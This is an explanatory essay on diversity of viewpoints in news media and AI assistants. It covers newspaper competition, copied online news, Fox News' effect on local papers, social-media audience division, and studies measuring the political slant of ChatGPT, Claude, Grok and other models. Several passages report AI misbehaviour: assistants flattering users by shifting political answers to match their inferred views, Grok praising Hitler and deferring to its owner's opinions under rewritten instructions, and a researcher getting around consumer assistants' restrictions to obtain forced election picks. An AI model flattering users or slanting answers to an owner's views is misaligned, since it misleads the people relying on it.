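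The more dependent papers cut more newsroom staff, and editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. These papers then printed less political news, so a competitor with no political content had reduced the supply of it. The papers also lost readers, who did not make up for it with news from elsewhere. There is some evidence that people voted more along party lines afterwards.

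The loss of advertising may still have made the surviving papers less alike. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, an earlier study of Craigslist, found that papers more dependent on classified advertising raised their subscription prices, lost circulation and became less alike. This fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's argument about price competition, because a paper with less advertising depends more on what readers pay. But few American towns still had two papers.

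### Copied news

Outlets can also save money by republishing other outlets' work. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) covers everything that French news media published online in 2013. The researchers used an algorithm to group articles about the same event, put them in order of publication and identify copied text. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories less than four minutes after they were published.

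In a 2017 version of the study, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud estimated that 32.6% of the content was original. On average, each original passage therefore appeared about three times, and someone who visited three sites could easily read the same paragraphs on all of them. There was much less distinct reporting than the number of sites suggested.

Readers partly corrected for this copying. Original material made up 57.8% of what they consumed, so it attracted about 2.8 times as much attention as the same amount of copied material. Investing in reporting therefore gained an outlet some audience, even when rivals copied the result within minutes.

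Copying reduces the variety of facts more than the variety of opinions. Two sites with opposite politics can publish the same agency report under different headlines and alongside different opinion columns. They can also choose different reports.

### How Fox News influenced local newspapers

Separately owned outlets can become more alike without copying one another. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) tested whether local newspapers moved to the right where more people watched Fox News. They compared phrases from the opening lines of 15.1 million articles that 718 papers published between 2005 and 2008 with the phrases of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. To isolate the effect of viewing, they used Fox's channel number, as Martin and Yurukoglu had done.

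Where Fox News was 11 places nearer the front of the cable lineup, households watched about 23 more minutes of it a month, and the local paper's slant was about a tenth of a standard deviation further right. At that rate, two more hours of viewing a month would move a paper's slant half a standard deviation to the right, about a quarter of the difference between Fox and MSNBC.

That is about twice the shift that earlier research implies. Combining Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate of Fox's effect on votes with Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimate of how slant follows votes gives about 0.24 standard deviations. The new estimate's margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the two are compatible, and the direction of the shift is better established than its size. The effect is also less certain when the researchers average the articles' scores instead of counting how many lean Republican.

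The most likely explanation is that Fox changed readers' politics and newspapers catered to their new views. Fox's channel number did not affect newspapers' slant until 2005–2008, about a decade after the channel's launch, and Fox's effect on votes also grew over time. The places where the researchers' model predicts the largest effect on votes also tend to be where it predicts the largest effect on newspapers. The study can't rule out that Fox also persuaded some journalists and owners directly.

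Borrowed material explains less of the shift, because papers also moved right in articles about local schools, hospitals and government, which Fox does not cover. Competition for readers would probably have pushed papers left, since in models like Hotelling's, most existing outlets move left when a rival enters on the right. Newspaper circulation was also no lower where Fox was easier to find.

A single widely watched channel can influence hundreds of newspapers that its owner doesn't control. Each publisher responds independently to local readers, but the same channel has influenced readers in many towns, so their papers shift in the same direction. Someone who watches Fox News and reads the local paper then finds less difference between them. A regulator who counted owners would miss this loss of diversity.

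The effect may differ between newspapers. In an earlier version of the study, Widmer, Galletta and Ash compared 305 newspapers with transcripts of the cable channels. Where Fox had more viewers, newspapers that had endorsed the Republican candidate in 1996 became more like Fox, while those that had endorsed the Democrat became less like it. That pattern would widen the range of viewpoints across newspapers. The newer version covers more newspapers and measures slant differently, but its main results don't separate newspapers by past endorsement, so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for an average shift to the right.

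### What the internet added

Online outlets can serve groups too small to support a local newspaper. If one adult in a thousand holds a certain political outlook, a town of 50,000 adults has only 50 such people, too few for a newspaper. The United States has about 260,000, enough for a website with a small staff. A newsletter needs even fewer, since 2,000 subscribers paying $50 a year provide $100,000. The internet thus eased the shortage of outlets that leaves minorities unserved in Steiner's model.

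Some of these outlets became important. The left-wing site Daily Kos, which began in 2002 as one person's blog, and the conservative site The Daily Wire were among the most-visited American news outlets in 2019. Bari Weiss, now at CBS News, started a newsletter in 2021 that grew into The Free Press, a news and opinion site that Paramount bought in 2025.

The articles available online cover a wide political range. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, scored about a million articles on politics and public affairs that some 100 leading American outlets published online in 2019. Two hired raters scored 3,759 articles from very left-wing to very right-wing without knowing which outlet had published them. The economists then trained a language model on most of these ratings and used it to score the remaining articles.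 Its scores correlated at 0.83 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a firm whose panels include people from the left, centre and right.

The model rated 5% of the articles as extremely left-leaning and 6% as extremely right-leaning, more than 100,000 in total. The study has no comparable figures from before the internet, so it can't show how much the range widened. It also leaves out Daily Kos and The Daily Wire, whose full text the economists could not reliably collect, so it may understate the range.

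Most of the strong slant was in opinion pieces, 43% of which were strongly slanted, compared with 2% of other articles. The share was 17% for national news and about 3% for local news. Opinion about national politics is usually cheaper to produce than local reporting, because columnists can rely on facts that other people gathered. Financial pressure that reduces the number of local reporters may therefore also increase partisan commentary, so a market can gain viewpoints while losing original reporting.

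### How divided online audiences are

Early evidence suggested that most people who read news online were not confined to one side. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the average conservative share of the audience on sites that conservatives visited, and subtracted the average conservative share on sites that liberals visited. The difference is 0 if both groups visit the same sites and 100 if they never share one. It was 7.5 for online news, compared with 3.3 for cable news, 10.4 for national newspapers and 24.3 for contact within families. Most people visited large mainstream sites, and those who visited extreme sites often visited mainstream ones too.

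Those figures measure which sites people visited, not which articles they read. The difference became more important as people began to get news through social media, where they see articles one at a time. By 2025, 54% of American adults got news that way, more than from television. Braghieri and colleagues found that 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. Two readers of The New York Times can therefore encounter quite different political views if one sees mainly its liberal columnists and the other mainly its conservative ones.

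To measure this, the economists calculated

*P* = (*S_R* − *S_D*) / 5

where *S_R* and *S_D* are the average slant of the articles that registered Republicans and registered Democrats open, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If the two groups open the same agency report on different sites, Gentzkow and Shapiro's measure counts them as completely separated, but *P* is zero because the text is the same.

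For news that people opened on Facebook in 2019, *P* was 0.16. The underlying difference in average slant was 0.78, or 89% of the difference between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article. When the economists gave every article the average slant of its outlet, *P* fell to 0.10. Studies that classify people only by the outlets they use, as most earlier research did, therefore probably understate how divided online audiences are.

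The Facebook data did not include party registration, so the economists estimated it from the political pages that users liked. But they got almost the same result from a separate panel, which recorded the web browsing of 1,613 registered Democrats and Republicans, including how they reached each article.

| How the reader arrived | Difference in slant between the parties' articles | Difference within the same outlet |
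|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| The outlet's homepage | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Search engine | 0.10 | Close to zero |

Democrats and Republicans who started from a homepage were almost as divided in what they read as those who came from social media, but only because they chose different outlets. Those who went to the same homepage read articles with much the same slant. Those who came from social media read articles with different slants even within the same outlet, although the estimate of 0.12 is only marginally significant. An outlet that publishes several viewpoints may therefore expose homepage readers to more of them than readers who come from social media.

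Most of the division on Facebook was already present in users' feeds. If users had opened articles at random from their feeds, *P* would have been only 17% lower. Much of this division came from friends, who tend to share users' politics and post articles from their own side. A feed of only friends' posts would have been at least 60% as divided as the actual one. Strongly slanted articles were also about four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely.

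These results come from one year and mainly one platform, so they don't show whether online audiences have become more or less divided since 2019. They suggest a limit to policies to increase the number of sources, the goal the Supreme Court endorsed in the Associated Press case. Braghieri and colleagues argue that such policies may not affect how people sort themselves within an outlet, but that changes to social media feeds could.

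Only 14% of the panel's 35,444 members opened even one political or public-affairs article from these outlets in the last three months of 2019, and those who did opened about 18 on average. The figures leave out television and headlines that people saw without clicking. Even so, people mostly did not read the wide range of viewpoints available online.

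## How far rival AI assistants differ in political values

When leading AI assistants take a political side, most of them lean moderately to the left by American standards. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the main exception. Rival assistants differ more in how readily they take a side than in which side they take. One assistant's answers can also change with the wording of a question or the politics of the person asking, sometimes by more than the difference between rival companies' assistants.

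An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and adds instructions and filters. Each step can affect the assistant's values, meaning the political and moral positions, priorities and refusals that show in its answers. Researchers usually see only the answers, so their results depend on what they ask and who judges the answers.

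### How Americans perceive the answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

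The companies' models still differed in perceived slant. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived left lean four times that of Google's (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They saw xAI's models as the second most slanted, although the company advertised them as unbiased. Google's Gemini 2.5 seemed neutral on 21 topics, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

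Readers placed an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba on the left. The answer argued for abolishing the death penalty because life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. These omissions slanted the answer, as omissions did in the two newspaper stories about unemployment in Mullainathan and Shleifer's example.

Readers' perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant, because an accurate answer can seem biased to someone who dislikes the facts. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about values. When they instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more.

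### How test conditions change the result

In June 2026 The Washington Post reused these questions to test six newer models. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model.

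| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 70% |
| Arya | Gab, a right-wing social network | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more answers that were purely right-leaning than any other model did, but its purely left-leaning answers outnumbered them. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles," yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

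The Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room to present a second side. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes repeating the test on two of the models and removing its restrictions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Post's test | 80% | 43% |
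| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about length or style | 34% | 9% |
| No such instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans favour that, so an answer that argues only against it is weak evidence of a model's party leanings. Even an instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to affect the answers, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts models to argue for one side.

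An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Under a stricter scoring that counted any preference for the left's arguments as a lean, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's leaned left. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, and the essay's author checked samples by hand. The repeat suggests that the Post exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but both the lean and the difference between the two companies remained.

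### Questionnaires and role-play

Most earlier tests used questionnaires. The most popular is the Political Compass, which uses people's responses to 62 statements to place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Since 2023, studies have repeatedly placed models in its left-libertarian quarter.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave this test to eight models in 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the scores considerably. They also showed that a model that picks answers at random averages out at the centre, so the smallest models can look moderate when they are hardly responding to the statements.

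A test of 16 leading models seems to contradict this. Antipov (2026) says in a Russian news report, *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, that reordering and rewording the questions barely changed the results, and that 15 of the models consistently landed on the left. Both findings can be true, because rewording can move a score a long way without it crossing the center. Most of the models Debevc and colleagues tested also leaned left-libertarian on average.

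Another weakness of questionnaires is that few people ask an assistant to rate 62 statements. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead tests eight models in 20 role-played disputes, such as one over a union drive at work. Each dispute has four stages, in which the model describes its reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, states what it won't compromise on before a deadline, and explains what it sacrificed. Versions of Grok, GPT and Claude then rate the replies for ten traits, five typical of liberals and five of conservatives. Claude is also one of the models tested. The ratings are combined into a score from −100 (entirely right-leaning) to +100 (entirely left-leaning).

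Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between disputes that this could be due to chance. The pressure of the later stages made models commit more firmly to a position but did not move them far in either direction.

The zero point is unreliable, because the judging models gave a deliberately balanced reply a score of about 16. Claude is 9 points to the left of that reply, Meta's Llama is 23 points to the left and Grok is 23 points to the right. This correction relies on a single reply, but other evidence supports it. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. Studies that use models as judges may therefore overstate how far left the tested models lean.

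### Comparisons from the second half of 2026

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked models from six companies to write speeches, opinion pieces, policy briefs and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Another model scored the 148,302 replies from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to 2 (only arguments in favour). Human readers have not yet finished checking these scores.

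A model's position on a proposal is its average over all the neutrally worded requests. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against. Its position is therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and the French model Mistral took similar positions across all the proposals, each with an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other five models. Grok's average correlation was 0.63, and it was more favourable than the others to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas and imprisoning children. OpenAI's model differed by writing mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Some of the similarity between models may come from the wording of the requests, since no model wrote mainly against any neutrally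 worded proposal.

All six models were closest on average to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though not by a statistically reliable margin. Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. Models from the same companies look left-leaning in American tests, partly because the political centre is further left in Sweden.

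A test before the American midterm elections showed much larger differences. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

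A forced choice doesn't measure how strong a preference is, so a model that slightly favours the Democrat in every race would score 100%, the same as one that strongly favours the Democrat. The two models also searched the web and found different material. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts from X, Musk's social network, in 41%. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developers' interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection also applies to most of the tests described here.

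Assistants differ in the same direction, but by less, when they can answer freely. The company Forum AI asked four assistants more than 3,100 questions about the news. When their answers were biased, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

### Differences between companies and within one model

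Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for every reader, an assistant writes a new answer for each user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much a user's stated politics changed the answers of six models, most of them released in 2025. They asked each model 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about the user, each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

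Part of the left lean in standard tests may be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When the models were asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when the questioner had revealed nothing. Most guessed that the questioner was a researcher or pollster. The models may therefore have been adapting their answers to an imagined user, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it.

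Users can get different answers without stating their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about the same policies in the vocabulary of opposing sides, for example "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants." Changing the wording moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 17% of cases for the seven models with public weights and 4% for the three closed models, which included the recent GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. But on multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides 21% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 less than 1%.

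Three of the studies allow a direct comparison between companies' models and between different conditions for one model.

| Measure | Largest gap between companies | Gap within one model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of survey questions answered more like Democrats | 7 points | 28–62 points, when the user is a conservative Republican |
| Average position on Swedish proposals, from −2 to 2 | 0.57 | At least 1.4, between requests to argue for and against |
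| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 73 points | 46 points for GPT-5.5, when the test's instructions are removed |

The figure of 1.4 is a lower bound, calculated from how often models followed an instruction to argue one side, which they did in at least 83% of texts in favour and 97% of texts against. Arguing either side on request serves the user and isn't a slant, but it means that one assistant can supply most of the positions that a market of rivals would.

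Large models can express a wide range of political views when they answer as different people. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven models take the Political Compass test as 200,000 invented people. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the compass, while the smallest models' answers covered 14–35%.

The last row of the table, which measures whether an assistant gives both sides, shows the opposite pattern, with a larger gap between companies than within GPT-5.5. Companies seem to have made different decisions about whether their assistants should give both sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) examined these decisions in 7,500 conversations with six companies' models. Scripted users revealed their opinions in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should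 be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

| Model | Abortion answers that took no side | Average position with strongly liberal users | Average position with strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | – | – |

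Positions are scored from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), excluding answers that took no side. Claude Opus 4.8 took a side in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than GPT's because those models took a side in only a minority of their answers.

A strong liberal and a strong conservative who both use GPT-5.5 will therefore read different views on abortion. Two people who reach The New York Times through social media may also read different views, but they could open each other's articles, while neither GPT-5.5 user sees the other's answers.

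All six models took sides on whether pineapple belongs on pizza and moved toward the user's opinion, so their restraint on abortion evidently reflects policy rather than inability. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers whatever the user believed. Grok conceded the most to people who doubt climate science.

An assistant's political answers also vary by language and version. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. Comparisons of companies can become outdated within months. In 2025 Americans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, but by late 2026 Grok was the only major assistant that most tests placed on the right.

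### Companies' own tests and stated values

Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models for political bias. They have an interest in good results, and each chose its own definition of bias. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for opposing positions on one of 150 topics. A model scores well if it helps equally with both requests. Other models grade the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, as eWeek reports in *Anthropic*.

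These scores measure how well a model serves users who know which side they want, but not how it answers users who have no side. A model could write excellent essays for both parties and still recommend the same party whenever a user asks for advice. That may be why Grok 4 scored well here while Grok 4.7's results in Convovo's test were lopsided, although the two tests also used different versions of the model.

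OpenAI tests for political bias by writing each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grading the answers, according to Timoneda. The test detects models that echo loaded language. Like Anthropic's test, it consists of single questions, so it can't show how a model adapts to what a user reveals over a conversation.

Both companies also publish the values they want their models to have, and their guidance on politics is similar. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force during Timoneda's study covered politics under headings such as "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits." In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need to use judgement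 when their instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic's constitution (2026) says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions on them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ more in structure than in political aims. OpenAI's is founded on faithfulness to what people want, within limits the company sets, while Anthropic's relies more on describing the character the company wants Claude to have. Neither company asks for a left-wing or right-wing assistant in its document. xAI also claims neutrality, and has instructed Grok to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions, as Khetan and Khetan note.

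Unlike the old party newspapers, most assistants declare no political side, so users have to discover differences in slant. Companies that promise neutrality also practice it differently. In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5 usually gave an opinion on abortion and adjusted it to the user, while Claude usually gave none.

### Why rival models resemble one another

Models from different companies give similar answers on many subjects besides American politics. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to react to 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models supported the posts of Ukrainian politicians and opposed those of Russia's ruling party.

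Models also give similar answers on subjects that have nothing to do with politics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many companies' models open-ended requests that have no single right answer. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them compared time to a river or a weaver. Since the models converged even where an original answer carried no risk, caution about politics is probably not the only reason for their political similarity.

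Researchers and commentators have proposed several causes:

- **Shared text.** Companies train their models on much the same web pages, books and articles. Models may also learn to trust scientific journals and mainstream news, whose conclusions on subjects such as climate change sound liberal in the United States.
- **Similar ratings.** People who rate answers during training tend to reward those that are agreeable and inoffensive, and companies write similar guidelines for them.
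- **Other models' output.** Companies can train a new model on text that an existing one wrote. The Decoder suggests that this may be one reason Grok so often leaned left in the Post's test.
- **Similar risks.** A bigoted answer does a company lasting damage, so developers train hard against it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* argues that this can also make models wary of ordinary conservative opinions that appear online alongside bigotry.

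The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes, because companies disclose little about their training and few outsiders can train two large models that differ in only one respect. But shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and Grok presumably learned from much the same web as GPT, yet they differ from GPT in opposite directions. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that closed models were more culturally progressive than those with public weights, which may reflect differences in later training.

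Training on similar material with similar methods can make rival assistants alike even if none copies another's answers, whereas rival news sites became alike by copying each other's articles.

### Chinese models and subjects that Beijing controls

Rival companies' assistants differ most clearly on subjects where the Chinese government restricts speech. When journalists tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which American assistants describe freely.

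The slant in Chinese assistants is mainly due to law. China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity, as Timoneda notes. A Chinese company that let its assistant argue for Taiwan's independence would risk its business. Adding more Chinese companies would not remove this supply-side cause of slant, because the same rules apply to all of them. In Besley and Prat's model, a government has to pay each additional outlet for its silence, but it can avoid those payments if it can make silence a condition of doing business.

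Despite the restrictions, DeepSeek's political positions are often similar to those of other models. In the Swedish study, its positions correlated at 0.81 on average with the other models', and in the Post's test it leaned left almost as often as GPT-5.5. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four leading models in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. Its answers reflect both the views common in its training text and the company's restrictions, which push it toward the government's views.

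DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a company abroad can retrain the models and run them without the filters on DeepSeek's website. Chinese restrictions may therefore affect users of the official app more than users of other products built on the same model.

### Who uses which assistant

The range of values among assistants matters less if most people use the same one or two. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to Timoneda. Grok offers a different view on migration, crime and gender, but someone who uses only ChatGPT never sees it.

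None of these studies recorded which assistants Democrats and Republicans choose, or how many people use several. If Republicans chose Grok and Democrats chose ChatGPT, the market would resemble a town in 1924 with two party newspapers, where few households read both. If members of both parties mostly use ChatGPT, they share a source, but it may give them different answers.

Politics may not yet matter much when people choose an assistant. Schaul reports that in a March 2026 survey by Westwood's lab, nearly half of Americans said they used AI for news at least occasionally, but few used it to help them understand politics. Westwood says supporters of both parties distrust AI's neutrality and do not use it to make voting decisions.

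Hall told the Post that people in the 2025 experiment preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using models that had been told to be neutral. This suggests less demand for partisan assistants than the audiences of Fox News and MSNBC might imply. But the participants judged single answers from unnamed models, and people may choose differently when picking a product to use every day.

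Hall told Harrison that users would feel less coerced if companies offered them a choice of assistants with different political views, but he also asked whether it is good for people to choose an AI that "only tells you things you already believe."

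## What has moved assistants' values: owners, users and governments

Elon Musk's company xAI moved many of Grok's political answers to the right in 2025, sometimes within days, by rewriting the instructions Grok receives before each conversation. Users' ratings contributed to a version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it. Governments have had mixed results. Chinese law holds every assistant offered to the public in China to the same limits on some subjects. In the United States, outside tests show no general move to the right among assistants since the president ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI.

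### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

Musk developed Grok as what he called a less censored alternative to rival chatbots, AFP reported in July 2025. He promised political neutrality, but often complained that Grok was too "woke." In June 2025, a user on X objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly." Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

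The next month, xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* lists the changes in order.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the claim in public, and xAI disabled the instruction |
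| By 6 July | xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler"; xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as mainstream media | Answers moved further right |
| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier version that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | – |

Grok 4, released that month, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering certain questions. When AFP asked about New York's mayoral election, its answer included the statement that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision." xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that when the model was asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or the company had said so that its answer would match. xAI then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. If the explanation is right, an owner's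 views can influence an assistant even when nobody has told it to follow them.

### Grok's slant before and after

The New York Times tested the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under versions that xAI had used on different dates. Grok would not answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May instructions, but it named the left when given the July ones.

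By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused the shift but gave Musk only partial control.

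Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political questionnaires later in 2025 and compared the results with tests from 2024. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, while ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama had not changed significantly, so the shift was not an industry trend. But Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew Research Center's questionnaire.

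Brookings attributes the shift in Grok's answers mainly to further training, not to instructions. In one exchange in July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and a new version released the next day named low birth rates instead. Outsiders who see such a change usually can't tell whether training or instructions produced it.

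Other measurements from 2025 put Grok to the left of centre. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells testing software, placed Grok 4 left of centre but to the right of most rivals. Andrew Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans had judged Grok the most left-wing model, although the published ranking by company put OpenAI furthest left.

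Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as the only "non-woke" assistant (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Three months later, in The Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 still gave more answers that were purely left-leaning than purely right-leaning. It argued only the right's side on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic, but there is no direct evidence.

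Other owners with a declared political aim have also had uneven results. In the Brookings test, Gab's Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when each was asked three times. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored as liberal. It runs on the search engine Perplexity, and its owner seems to have changed little except the sources.

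### Grok's election picks and its searches

*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the underlying counts for Convovo's forced-choice test, which asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol about each of 479 midterm races three times.

| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Declined to choose | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Chose the model's more frequent party | 1,082 (Democratic) | 952 (Republican) |

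The widely reported figures of 97% and 92% leave out refusals and picks from other parties. Across all answers, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66%.

Convovo then turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier sample of 30 races without search, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok made three choices, all Democrats. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, concludes that GPT's lean comes from the trained model and Grok's from what it searches for.

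That fits the earlier finding that Grok without its special instructions resembled its rivals. But a refusal doesn't show which candidate a model would have favoured, and the larger test changed two conditions at once. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of text that Convovo had not written and could not read. This text may contain instructions from xAI, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

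Grok's sources also vary with the question. In Convovo's test, it often found conservative voter guides. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which traced how five models researched Senate races, found that Grok relied heavily on The New York Times. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to answer Convovo's question until Parikh found ways around their restrictions, so few ordinary users would have seen these picks.

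### An encyclopedia written by Grok

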